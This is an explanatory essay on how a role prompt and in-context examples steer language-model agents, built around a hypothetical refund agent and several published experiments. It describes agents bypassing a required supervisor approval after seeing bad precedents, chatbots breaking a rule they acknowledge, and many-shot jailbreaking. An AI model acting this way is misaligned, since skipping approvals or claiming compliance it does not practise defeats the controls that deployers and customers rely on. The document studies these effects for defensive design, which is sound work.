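# How an assigned role affects the way language-model agents follow examples in their context

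## Roles, examples and the ways they can match

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies now use these models as agents, which can look up an order, edit a file or send a payment, and which keep going until a task is finished. Whoever deploys an agent usually gives it a role, such as "you are a refund agent for a retailer". While working, the agent also sees examples of how it or others handled earlier cases. Both the role and the examples affect what the agent does. It is much less clear how they interact, and in particular whether an agent follows an example more readily when the example shows someone in the agent's own role.

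### What goes into an agent's context

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where an LLM is a large language model and a tool is a program the model can call. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common form of this loop, ReAct. The model writes a thought about the state of the task and then an action. Software carries out the action and returns an observation, such as the details of an order, and the model receives the whole trace before its next step. Formally, the model draws its next thought r and action a from a probability distribution P(r, a | c, h), where c is the general set-up and the task, and h is all earlier thoughts, actions and observations.

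Engineers call everything to the right of the bar in the formula the context. The context includes instructions, past cases and database results, with no separate term for examples, and all of them shift the same distribution.

The system prompt is the part of the context that the deployer writes in advance to set out the agent's job, rules and tools. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, calls this text a developer message and reserves "system" for messages from OpenAI itself. It also uses "role" for the label that marks where a message came from (system, developer, user, assistant or tool). This is easy to confuse with the everyday sense of "role", the job or identity that a deployer assigns to an agent.

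Researchers often treat a role in this everyday sense as a kind of persona. In *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs*, Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2024) use the two words interchangeably for the character a model plays, as distinct from the profile of the user it serves. Their survey covers models that act as engineers, software testers and doctors. One line is enough to set up such a character, such as "You are a mathematician", an example given by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *From Persona to Personalization*. For a deployed agent, it helps to distinguish the role the deployer assigned from the persona, the character the model actually speaks and acts as, which it may infer from the rest of the context. For example, a refund agent whose context is full of curt, impatient exchanges could end up with a persona that nobody assigned.

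In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from a few demonstrations in its context, without any change to its weights. A demonstration shows a situation and a response to it, which for a simple task can be a question and its answer. Demonstrations for an agent are more often full records of past tasks, including every thought, action and observation.

Gupta and colleagues tested such records on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent runs errands through nine simulated apps, including ones for email, payments and shopping. An agent given the record of the most similar solved task scored 29 points higher than an agent given no demonstrations, and 16 points higher than one given a fixed record written by a person. Some of the 16-point gap may come from who wrote the records, since a model wrote the selected ones. The experiment did not test the effect of roles, because the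 records came from the same kind of assistant on the same kind of errand.

### A refund agent with bad precedents

In a hypothetical example, a retailer's refund agent can pay out up to $200 on its own but needs a supervisor's approval for anything above that. A customer writes that a $340 coffee machine arrived broken. The agent's context also contains records of six earlier cases, which the retailer's software retrieved because they resemble this one. In each case, a fellow refund agent paid out more than $200 without asking anyone, and the customer was satisfied. The records describe what those agents did, but don't instruct this agent to skip approval.

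The six records could instead come from code review, the work of checking other people's software before it goes live. The company requires a second engineer to approve any change to its payment software, and in each record the reviewer put the change live alone. The skipped check and the good outcome are the same as before, but the job and the field are different.

It matters to the retailer which set of records has more influence, because an agent that learns its job by following a few good records can also learn to skip a control by following a few bad ones. If an agent follows records more readily when they match its role, then records from agents in the same job, which a deployer would most naturally supply, are also the most dangerous when they are wrong.

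The published experiment closest to this scene is in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026). The researchers gave a simulated company's procurement chatbot an environmental rule in its system prompt and a list of suppliers in which certified ones cost nearly twice as much as the others. Telling the chatbot that a peer had escaped an audit significantly lowered compliance in two of the twelve models, by 41 points in Nemotron 3 Super and 28 in Grok 4.1 Fast. Telling it that a peer had been fined raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92% at the lowest level of enforcement.

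These were short reports about peers rather than demonstrations, and the agent's role never changed. The result could also mean either that a model treats a peer's conduct as a sign of what is normal or that it infers punishment is unlikely. The refund records would be ambiguous in the same way, since they show both that colleagues skip approval and that nothing happened to them.

### Where examples come from and who controls them

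Few-shot examples are the demonstrations a deployer writes into the prompt, and they are the easiest to control. Unlike almost everything else in the context, they can all be read by the deployer before the agent goes live. Anthropic recommends a small, varied set of typical cases over a long list of exceptions.

The user and the model both write the earlier turns of a conversation, so a lapse early in a long exchange becomes an example for the rest of it. Deployers can also add turns. OpenAI lets developers send "assistant" messages that the assistant never produced, so an agent's history can show it doing something it never did. When a conversation grows too long, some systems have the model summarise the older part and continue from the summary, so the summary determines which earlier examples remain in context.

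Memory is harder to vet. Many agents keep notes or records of finished tasks, and software retrieves some of them when a new request comes in. The deployer owns these records and decides how they are retrieved, but their content comes from the agent's past work and, indirectly, from the customers it served. Agents tend to repeat a stored response when a new task resembles the old one, which researchers call experience following, so an agent that handles one refund badly can repeat the mistake in later conversations.

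Skill files are written guides to one type of task, often with worked examples. The agent receives them along with policy documents, emails and web pages. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, loads files named CLAUDE.md at the start and searches for others as it works. Anyone who can edit the folder controls the files in it, while outsiders control the content of customers' attachments and public web pages.

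The last route is through other agents. A lead agent may hand part of a job to sub-agents, which each return a summary of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The lead agent doesn't see most of the material they read, and whoever runs a sub-agent has some control over what it passes on. Agents in a group also adjust to one another, which is useful when the group is right. Tseng and colleagues describe conformity, in which an agent that has strayed from the group's goal changes course after the others criticize it.

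AI companies rank the parties an agent answers to. Anthropic names three for Claude: Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its models, and the end users. OpenAI has a "chain of command" in which a developer's instructions outrank a user's, while assistant messages, tool results and quoted text have no authority. In March 2026, OpenAI still described that chain as the core of its approach.

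The ranking only sorts instructions, and a record of a colleague skipping approval isn't an instruction. An agent can therefore rank every message correctly and still drift towards what the record shows. OpenAI also intends that lower-level content, including the assistant's own earlier messages, should not influence how the assistant interprets higher-level principles, but it concedes that its production models do not yet fully follow the document.

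### Role match, domain match and task similarity

The refund records and the code-review records differ in several ways at once. If the agent skipped approval more often after the refund records, the reason could be that they show its own job (role match), that they come from its own field of work, its operational domain (domain match), or that they look like the request in front of it (task similarity). Here is how some possible records compare when the request is a $340 refund for a broken coffee machine:

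| Record in the context | Role match | Domain match | Task similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refund agent pays $310 for a broken toaster without approval | Yes | Yes | High |
| A store manager refunds a $340 coffee machine without the approval the rules demand | No | Yes | High |
| A refund agent issues a new returns label without the required identity check | Yes | Yes | Low |
| A refund agent books $340 of personal travel expenses without approval | Yes | No | Low |
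| An engineer puts a change to payment software live without a second signature | No | No | Low |

Task similarity is a matter of degree and depends on what one compares. Gupta and colleagues compared the wording of task descriptions, which a separate model had converted into numbers. By that measure, the engineer's record differs greatly from a case about a broken coffee machine. Yet it contains the same decision the refund agent faces, which is whether to go ahead without a required approval. A search by wording would rarely retrieve such a record, but the record could still be harmful if it entered the agent's context another way.

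In ordinary use, examples that match an agent's task tend to match its role too. The cases most like a new refund request are other refund requests, which other refund agents handled. Separating the two kinds of match takes a deliberate experiment, and no published experiment appears to have done this for agents that use tools.

*The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026) compares how story and personality affect the way agents gather information. It uses three investigation games that have the same stages, limits and types of action but different stories: a disease outbreak, a fault in a company's computers, and a diamond theft. Agents given one of ten personalities, such as "methodical and thorough", played all three games. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in how agents gathered information as the personality did. Agents read more documents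 in the computing story and talked to more people in the medical one, although both games offered the same underlying decisions.

The design can't show whether domain matters more than role, because the two changed together. The agent's job changed with the story, from student investigator to support engineer to detective. The personas were learning styles, and the experimenters deliberately left job roles out of them, so the comparison shows that role and domain together outweighed personality. The games also included no demonstrations. A test of the refund agent could use the same method, keeping the decision fixed while changing who acts in the records and where.

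### Copying a format, a manner or a decision

Uptake means that an agent does what the demonstrations show, whether that is good, neutral or harmful. Suppose the records from the refund agent's colleagues all end with "Case closed", use a breezy tone ("No worries, all sorted!") and show refunds paid without approval. The agent might copy the format by adding the closing line, or the manner of speech by sounding breezy. It might also copy the decision by paying the $340 without asking, which is the only one of the three that bypasses one of the retailer's controls.

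Whether a model matches its examples in one way doesn't show whether it matches them in another. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, measured format and decision separately. They gave models 64 demonstrations as earlier turns of a conversation. Half the requests were harmless and half were harmful, but all received helpful answers that opened with the same words. They then gave the model a new harmful request and recorded whether it kept the opening and whether it showed harmful compliance, meaning that it carried out a request it had been trained to refuse.

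When the opening was "Answer:", Llama-3.1-8B kept it in 86.9% of its refusals, copying the format while rejecting the content. When the opening was "Sure I can help with that!", Gemma-4-31B kept it in 52.1% of the answers in which it complied but only 0.1% of its refusals. A copied opening is therefore strong evidence that Gemma complied, but weak evidence of whether Llama did. Both are fairly small models answering questions in a chat, so the figures may not carry over to an agent with a payment tool, but they show that we can't generally infer a model's conduct from the format it copies.

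An agent's statements about a rule are also an unreliable guide to whether it follows the rule. In the procurement experiment, Okamoto and colleagues classified 6,743 responses that broke the environmental rule, and 96% of them mentioned the rule in their stated reasoning. The chatbot typically acknowledged the regulation but still recommended the uncertified supplier. A refund agent could likewise explain the $200 limit correctly to the customer in the same message that confirms an unapproved $340 payment. To find out whether the agent has adopted its colleagues' habit, the retailer has to check the log of tool calls to see whether a supervisor approved the payment before it went out.

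## Estimating how many examples change an agent's behaviour

The retailer's refund agent has six records of unapproved payments in its context. Researchers have tried to calculate whether a number like six is enough to change a model's behaviour, or whether it would take sixty. They treat a language model as if it weighed evidence. The model has an initial tendency towards or against a behaviour, called its prior, and each demonstration makes that behaviour slightly more likely. At the crossover point, the demonstrated behaviour becomes more likely than the default.

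### How the evidence adds up

The most useful version of this calculation for a deployer is by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They start with two possibilities. Let c be the behaviour in the demonstrations, such as paying large refunds without approval, and let c′ be whatever the agent would do otherwise. If the context x contains N demonstrations, Bayes' rule gives the odds of c against c′:

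p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The first bracket is the prior odds, before any demonstrations. The second is the ratio of the demonstrations' probability under c to their probability under c′. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log odds are a prior term plus an evidence term. Log odds of 0 mean an even chance, and log odds of −6 mean a chance of about 1 in 400. Log odds of L correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), which traces an S-shaped curve as L rises.

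For the evidence term, Bigelow and colleagues assume that a demonstration lowers a hypothesis's score by a fixed amount whenever the two disagree. If all N demonstrations show c, the score of c stays the same and the score of c′ falls by N units, so the evidence should grow linearly with N. In practice, later demonstrations add less evidence than earlier ones. The decline follows a power law, which also appears in many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills the context with demonstrations of a model obeying harmful requests. The nth demonstration therefore contributes A/n^α, where A is the contribution of the first one and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the contributions shrink. Together, N demonstrations contribute roughly γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1−α). If α is 0.5, four times as many demonstrations provide only twice as much evidence.

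The last term comes from activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour without changing its prompt. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers averaged the activations for answers that fit a persona, subtracted the average for answers that didn't, and added a multiple m of the difference back in while the model was running. Each unit of steering adds a constant a to the log odds, whatever the prompt contains. The full formula is

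log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the log of the prior odds without steering. Setting the log odds to zero and solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

An ordinary deployer doesn't steer activations, so m is zero and the crossover depends on b, γ and α. If b is positive, the behaviour is the default and needs no demonstrations.

### What the experiments measured

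Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas: the "dark triad" of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, a moral nihilist, and someone who believes life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 questions asking whether a given statement was something the model would say. The answer that fitted the persona was "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model couldn't score well by repeating one word. The demonstrations were 0 to 128 earlier chat turns in which the assistant had always answered as the persona would.

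The main tests used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. At each number of demonstrations, the researchers drew 100 random sequences and averaged the probability that the model gave to the persona's answer. They fitted a, b, γ and α separately for each model and persona. On held-out data, the formula's predictions correlated with the models' probabilities at 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. The predicted and observed crossover points correlated at 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen.

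Those correlations are very high, but they come from leaving out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicting the curves for those strengths. The fit had already used every number of demonstrations up to 128, so the result doesn't show that a deployer could test an agent with eight examples and predict what it would do with a hundred.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tried to predict how models behave in long contexts from how they behave in short ones. They trained small models from scratch on artificial sequences of symbols, fitted four competing formulas to the first 5% of each learning curve, and used them to predict the remaining 95%. Their own Bayesian formula did best, with a typical error of about 5% of the average probability, compared with 6% for a power law and 8% and 11% for the other two. This is encouraging,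 although models trained on artificial symbols are very different from a refund agent.

Other results from Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the number of examples needed in the persona tests may not apply to a deployed agent. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model, followed the same formula but took on the personas after only a few demonstrations. On Llama-3.1-8B, the crossover came later for narcissism than for the other personas, possibly because the narcissism statements give a weaker signal of the trait. The formula also describes averages, so a single set of records can have more or less influence than average.

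An agent's records are also much longer than a yes-or-no answer. In Arora and colleagues' artificial data, models generally learned faster from longer examples, so six full case records could have more effect than six one-word answers. Nobody has fitted the formula to an agent with a payment tool, but the shape of the curve carries over. It stays flat for a while and then climbs steeply, so an agent that handled a few bad examples without trouble may still change its behaviour when a few dozen accumulate.

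### Two ways to reach the same crossover

Suppose an agent has b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5 for the habit of skipping approval. These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy. The evidence from N records is the square root of N, which reaches 6 at 36 records, so the crossover point is 36.

The agent's role could lower that number in two ways. Being told "you are a refund agent" might make the model more inclined to pay without asking even before it has seen any records, which would raise b to, say, −4. The square root of N then only has to reach 4, and the crossover falls to 16. Alternatively, the role might leave the prior alone but give more weight to records of other refund agents, which would raise γ to 1.5. Now 1.5 times the square root of N has to reach 6, and the crossover again falls to 16. The probability of uptake in each case is:

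| Records in the context | Starting case (b = −6, γ = 1) | Higher prior (b = −4, γ = 1) | Heavier examples (b = −6, γ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 5% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 50% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% | 95% |
| 64 | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

Even a perfectly accurate measurement at a single number of records can't distinguish a higher prior from heavier examples. A retailer that tested its agent only with 16 records would get 50% in both cases. With 4 records, the higher prior gives 12% and the heavier examples give 5%. With 36 records, the higher prior gives 88% and the heavier examples give 95%.

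The two effects call for different precautions. A higher prior starts the agent closer to the crossover, so every record of skipped approval becomes more dangerous, including those from code review. Examples that carry more weight are a problem only where the records match the role. Only a difference in γ between matching and non-matching records would mean that the agent follows examples more readily because they match.

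Testing the agent with no records would isolate the prior, since there are no examples to weigh, but it takes many runs. Bigelow and colleagues could read the probability of "yes" or "no" directly from the model. A retailer usually has to run the agent and count unapproved payments, and in 1,000 runs the prior of −6 would produce two or three and the prior of −4 about eighteen. Testing with several different numbers of records is more practical. A higher prior adds the same amount to the starting case's log odds at every number of records (2 units in this example), whereas heavier examples add an amount that grows from 1 unit at 4 records to 3 at 36.

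Four records add exactly 2 units of log odds with or without the role, but they raise uptake by less than 2 percentage points in the starting case and by 10 points with the role's higher prior. The S-shaped curve is steeper near the middle than at the bottom, so the larger percentage-point increase doesn't mean that the examples work better under the role.

The crossover is also sensitive to α, which is hard to guess in advance. If α were 0.6 instead of 0.5 and nothing else changed, the starting agent's crossover would rise from 36 records to 88. A deployer should estimate α from the agent's own curve and treat the result as a rough range.

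The formula also suggests that a few good records could sharply reduce uptake. If 9 of the 36 records showed a colleague asking for approval, they would cancel 9 of the other 27, leaving 18. The evidence would fall from 6 units to 3, and uptake from 50% to 5%. But the persona experiments never mixed opposing demonstrations, so they did not test this prediction.

### Does a role prompt set the prior?

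Bigelow and colleagues changed the prior by steering activations, without a role prompt. Treating "you are a refund agent" as a change in b extends their result and needs its own test, because a sentence in the system prompt could raise or lower the prior, change how much weight the examples carry, or do both.

There is some evidence that prompts and steering act on the same directions in a model's activations. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes research that found directions for traits such as sycophancy. Adding such a direction produced the trait, much as steering did in the persona experiments. System prompts and examples in the context also shifted the model along these directions. A role prompt therefore plausibly works like a certain amount of steering, but the research doesn't establish that this amount stays the same whatever examples follow, which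 the formula requires.

An older experiment gives a reason for caution. In *PICLe*, Choi and Li (2024) tried to make small models answer as 99 different personas, using the same kind of yes-or-no statement. With no instruction or examples, Llama-2 gave the persona's answer 65.5% of the time. Telling it to assume the persona by name lowered this to 53.9%. Adding a one-sentence description of the persona raised it to 74.9%, and three random examples with no instruction raised it to 79.7%. In a second model, Vicuna, neither instruction made any real difference, while three random examples raised the figure from about 50% to 72.8%.

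Naming a persona can shift a model's behaviour in the wrong direction or have no effect, even in a model that responds strongly to examples. The numbers are probably out of date, because newer models follow instructions much better and a job like refund agent is more familiar than some of the 99 personas. The main comparison also didn't combine persona instructions with examples, the combination that matters for a deployed agent.

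Choi and Li's method tries to measure directly how much weight an example carries. They trained a copy of the model on statements about a persona, then scored each statement by how much more likely it was under the copy than under the original. This score is the comparison in the second bracket of Bayes' rule, with the original model standing in for c′. Llama-2 reached 88.1% with the three highest-scoring examples, against 84.6% with the three most similar to the question. The advantage nearly vanished when the researchers used only statements that the persona would agree with. Their method then reached 93.1%, compared with 92.4% for choosing by similarity and 91.5% for choosing at random.

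For the refund agent, this suggests asking what a record reveals about the person in it. A routine $40 refund matches the agent's role perfectly but gives almost no evidence about skipping approval, because careful and careless agents would both have paid it. A $310 refund without approval is strong evidence, because a careful agent wouldn't have done that. A match with the role can add weight only if the record also helps distinguish careful agents from careless ones.

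### What safety training changes

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and avoid certain behaviours. In the same formula, this training could either lower the prior for a bad behaviour or make each demonstration of it count for less. If training lowered the invented agent's b from −6 to −10, the crossover would rise from 36 records to 100, which helps, but a long context can hold that many. If training reduced γ to zero instead, no number of records would be enough.

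Arora and colleagues designed their formula partly to tell these possibilities apart. In log odds, it has the same two parts as the formula of Bigelow and colleagues:

log odds = log(ρ⁺ / ρ⁻) + K·n·log(P⁺ / P⁻)

Here ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the prior probabilities of the demonstrated task and of the alternatives, and n is the number of examples. P⁺ and P⁻ are the likelihoods of an example under the demonstrated task and under the alternatives. K measures how efficiently the model learns from each example. Unlike γN^(1−α), this evidence term grows linearly with n, so later examples add as much as earlier ones.

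In the artificial experiments, each small model learned five random processes for producing symbols, then received further training on only one. A modest amount of this training shifted the prior sharply towards the favoured process but left what the model had learned about the others largely intact, so examples could bring a suppressed process back. Larger models needed more training before the suppression held. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, instead changed what the models had learned about all five processes, including the favoured one.

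To see whether this held for a real model, Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its developer trained it to follow instructions. The tests included harmful requests and three unwelcome personas. The trained version had a lower prior for the unsafe behaviours, but with enough examples both versions showed them. The researchers conclude that instruction training mostly changed the prior and left the model just as able to learn the behaviour from its context.

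This is good evidence about one small model from 2024, but weaker evidence about current models, since developers now put far more effort into training after the initial stage. Arora and colleagues suggest that their result may reflect how little computation went into that later training. The preference-training result also shows that some methods change more than the prior. Still, a deployer shouldn't take an agent's refusal to skip approval in a short test as proof that it will refuse after a hundred bad records, because a low prior and a real resistance to examples look the same when there are few examples.

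Across seven instruction-trained models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, Arora and colleagues' formula fitted the learning curves about as well as three formulas with no Bayesian basis. One of those, a logistic curve, fitted slightly better on average. The prior and the weight of each example are useful for describing a curve, but a good fit doesn't show what happens inside the model, and Arora and colleagues don't claim to have shown that models reason by Bayes' rule.

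### Inferring a character or copying a pattern

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues is one account of what happens inside a language model. A language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing, which requires it to simulate many kinds of people and characters. Later training refines one of these characters, the helpful Assistant that users talk to. On this account, what a model learns from an episode depends on what sort of character would show the behaviour in it.

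Marks and colleagues draw their main evidence from training, where a narrow lesson can have broad effects. A model that learned to write insecure code for ordinary requests also began to express a wish to harm people. This broader change disappeared when researchers changed the training prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, although the code was essentially the same. Marks and colleagues explain that writing insecure code suggests malice when nobody asked for it, but only a willingness to follow instructions when the user did.

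If demonstrations in a context work the same way, the refund records matter because of what the agent can infer from them about refund agents. A colleague who ignores the $200 limit looks careless. A record should harm the agent's behaviour much less if the colleague skipped approval because the supervisor had waived it for a faulty batch of coffee machines, since that colleague seems to be following instructions.

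A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that much of the evidence for *the persona selection model* would have seemed to support it whichever way the results had come out. If the model trained on insecure code had stayed friendly, the commenter reasoned, that too would have looked like the model playing a character, since most people who write insecure code are inexperienced rather than malicious. A co-author of the essay replied that the training examples were too blatant to pass for honest mistakes. The commenter still wanted to see surprising predictions made in advance, which is a fair demand. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

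The rival view is that a model can continue a pattern without inferring anything about who produced it. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have proposed two mechanisms that would allow this. Induction heads are components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and raise the probability of whatever followed it. For example, an induction head could reproduce "payment sent" after "refund requested" because that sequence has already appeared six times. Task vectors are compact internal summaries of the rule linking inputs to outputs in a set of examples, which the model applies to the new input.

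The success of the Bayesian formula doesn't settle the dispute. Bigelow and colleagues also tested a task without a persona, in which the examples mislabelled sentences about finance according to a fixed scheme. The model needed many more examples to learn the scheme than to take on a persona, but the same formula predicted its behaviour with a correlation of 0.96, so an S-shaped curve can appear even when there is no persona to infer. In the persona tests, the balance of "yes" and "no" answers rules out simple repetition, but a model could still have learned a rule about which kinds of statement get which answer.

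The accounts differ on what a role match should do. The Bayesian formula makes no prediction until someone specifies the alternatives the model is choosing between. If the behaviour in question is "refund agents here skip approval", a role match increases γ, because a record from code review is weak evidence for it. If the behaviour is "people at this company skip approval", a role match has little effect on γ, because the code review record counts almost as much as one about a refund.

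The persona selection model implies that records of an agent's own job should usually influence it more than records of other jobs, since they show what sort of refund agent fits the context. It also implies that examples of one kind of carelessness should make other kinds more likely. Issuing a returns label without the required identity check is quite different from paying $340 without approval, but a careless character might do both. By the same reasoning, records of a reckless engineer could also have some influence if the language model infers that carelessness is normal at the company.

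If the agent copies patterns, the similarity between situations should matter more. The record of a store manager refunding a $340 coffee machine without approval should strongly influence the refund agent, even though their job titles differ, while the returns-label record should have little influence. A matching title would matter only because it adds a few shared words. A task vector complicates this, because a summary as abstract as "skip the required check" could carry over from one job to another without the model inferring any character.

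A deployer could compare these explanations by changing only the job title in a set of otherwise identical records. If the agent made more unapproved payments with the title "refund agent" than with "store manager", copying actions alone would not easily explain the difference. If the title made no difference, the resemblance between the cases would better explain why such records influence the agent.

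## Choosing examples for a role and managing the ones an agent stores

Whoever sets up the refund agent has to decide, before anyone has run that comparison, whether to give the agent a role, which past cases to show it, and what it may store from its own work. Most research on these decisions measures how often a model gets its task right. This is only indirect evidence of how much a model follows its examples, since it can succeed by following a good example or by ignoring a bad one.

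### Whether a role prompt helps

An expert role tends to improve how a model writes but can make the model less accurate. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested twelve personas, including a mathematician, a software engineer and a safety monitor, on six fairly small models. Each persona came in three lengths, from a bare label ("You are a mathematician") to a description of about 150 tokens. Another language model graded answers to open-ended questions on a scale of 1 to 10. Long personas matched to the type of question raised scores by 0.65 points for extracting information from text and 0.60 for science, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding. The gains came mostly from tone and format. When a model with the writer persona drafted an email to a supervisor, it added a subject line and a list of points for feedback, and its grade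 rose from 7 to 9.

On MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest one and 66.3% with the longest. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona pushes a model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts, but they didn't test this explanation directly. Some of the loss may instead come from the persona interfering with how the model chooses an answer letter. With a "helpful assistant" persona, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on social science fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and it seems unlikely that the model lost nearly all its knowledge of social science.

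The MMLU test combined a persona with examples by placing five solved questions before each new one. But the examples were all ordinary exam questions with correct answers, and none featured anyone in the persona's job, so the result doesn't show whether a role makes matching examples more influential.

In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models without any examples and found larger gains from expert roles, but also large losses. On a set of algebra problems, a role raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 72% to 80%, compared with a plain request to think step by step. On science questions, it lowered Phi-4's accuracy from 65% to 40%. The largest gain was 44 points, for Gemma3-12b on the algebra problems, up from 23%. Guessing would give 20%, but the same model solved about 85% of another set of maths problems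 without a role, so the role probably changed how Gemma presented its answers more than how well it did algebra.

A role may not have to match the task to help. Hu and colleagues found that a matching persona generally worked better than a random one in Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary chat model. But in two models trained on another model's reasoning, nearly every persona improved the answers to reasoning, coding and science questions, whether or not it matched. The researchers think the extra text itself may have led these models to reason for longer.

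For the refund agent, a short role line is a reasonable default, since the agent writes to customers and tone matters. The loss on MMLU may not carry over to the $200 limit, because the agent can read the limit in its instructions and doesn't have to recall it from training. Still, the retailer should run the same requests with and without the role, especially ones that involve calculations. A longer role can be worthwhile if it describes careful conduct. On a set of prompts designed to defeat safety training, the long safety-monitor persona raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9%, about twice the gain from the bare label.

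### Where the examples go in the prompt

A deployer also has to choose which type of message holds the examples. Rouzegar and Makrehchi (2025) compared five layouts in *The Impact of Role Design in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*. They use "role" only for the label on a message, and their experiments assign no job or identity. They gave four models three examples in one of three layouts: everything in one user message, the instructions in a system message and the examples in a user message, or each example as a user's question followed by an assistant's answer. The other two layouts had no examples.

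Examples laid out as conversation turns usually worked best. On commonsense questions, GPT-3.5 scored 73 out of 100 with this layout and 69 with everything in one message. It also followed the requested answer format every time, compared with 20% of the time with a single message. On film reviews, Llama-2-13B scored 93 with conversation turns and 64 with a single message. There were exceptions. On commonsense questions, for example, the same Llama model scored 28 with conversation turns and 36 with a single message.

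In mathematics, GPT-3.5 scored 53 with no examples but only 24 with three examples laid out as conversation turns. The example answers were single letters, and the model copied that format, giving a letter without working through the problem. When the prompt asked for the reasoning first, the conversation layout scored highest, at 58. These are old models, but the mistake is easy to repeat. If the refund agent's examples contain only a request and "Refund issued", the agent may learn to answer without checking anything.

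The results also suggest that a model copies a format more faithfully when the examples look like its own earlier replies. If the same is true of decisions, six unapproved refunds would be more dangerous as assistant turns than as quoted records. Rouzegar and Makrehchi measured only correct answers and format, so their experiment didn't test this.

### Which examples to add

The usual method is to choose past tasks that resemble the new one. Gupta and colleagues compared the lists of numbers that represent two task descriptions, u for the new task and v for a stored one, by their cosine similarity:

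sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The agent receives the full record of whichever stored task has the highest value. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, the results on the standard test tasks were:

| Records shown to the agent | Tasks solved | Tasks solved in repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 22.0% |
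| One fixed record, written by a person | 50.6% | 40.5% |
| One random record, produced by a model | 58.9% | 43.5% |
| One record of the most similar task | 64.0% | 57.1% |
| Two random records | 58.9% | 45.8% |
| Two records chosen as a set | 65.8% | 61.3% |

In the table, the most similar record scores 13.4 points higher than the handwritten one, less than the 16 points given in the paper's introduction. Most of that gap came from replacing the handwritten record with a random one from a real agent, which added 8.3 points. Choosing the most similar record added another 5.1. Similarity mattered more for consistency, where it raised the share of tasks that the agent solved in repeated runs by 13.6 points, while the switch from a handwritten to a random record added 3.0.

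Choosing records as a set means looking for ones that together cover all the steps of a task. Suppose an agent has to split a restaurant bill and then email everyone their share. Ranked separately, the two records most similar to the task might both be about splitting bills, which leaves the agent with no example of sending the email. Gupta and colleagues used a method that scores how much of the new task's description the chosen records cover together, so it favors a second record that covers something the first one lacks.

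The likelihood ratio in Choi and Li's persona experiments is a different criterion. It measures how much more likely an example x becomes once a model has been trained on the persona:

δ(x) = log p_persona(x) − log p_original(x)

Subtracting the original model's score makes the chosen examples more effective. When Choi and Li ranked examples only by their probability under the retrained model, Llama-2 gave the persona's answer 72.1% of the time, compared with 88.1% for the full method. For a persona interested in literature, the top examples under the simpler ranking were bland sentences such as "Books are an important part of my life," which are likely under almost any model, whatever the persona. Ranking by the likelihood ratio produced longer and more specific statements, including one about the pleasure of reading for hours at a time.

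For a refund request on a broken $340 coffee machine, a similarity search would return records of other broken appliances. A likelihood ratio based on the records of careful refund agents would favour cases that show this care, such as one where an agent held a $210 refund until a supervisor replied. The appliance records are probably better for showing how to process a return, and the records of careful handling for showing how a refund agent should behave.

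The two methods also differ in how easily a person can check the examples. Choi and Li's method picks one set for the persona and uses it for every request, so the retailer could read it all before the agent goes live. A similarity search chooses again for each request, and nobody can review every combination in advance. However, nobody appears to have tried the likelihood ratio on agents that use tools. The ratio had little advantage once every candidate fitted the persona, so a retailer might get most of the benefit just by removing records of careless work.

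### How many examples, and how much of each

Careful selection matters most when there are few examples. In Choi and Li's experiments on Llama-2, raising the number of examples from three to ten improved random selection from 79.7% to 87.9% and selection by likelihood ratio from 88.1% to 92.3%. Ten random examples did about as well as three chosen by likelihood ratio, and the gap between the two methods fell from 8.4 points to 4.4.

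Extra examples cost far more for an agent because the model receives the records again at every step. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, each additional full record added around 100,000 tokens to a task, and showing two records instead of one raised the average cost per task by 40%. The best pair of records raised the share of tasks solved by only 1.8 points over the best single record, though the gain was 4.2 points for tasks solved in repeated runs. A retailer that handles thousands of refunds a day may well decide that one good record is enough for routine cases.

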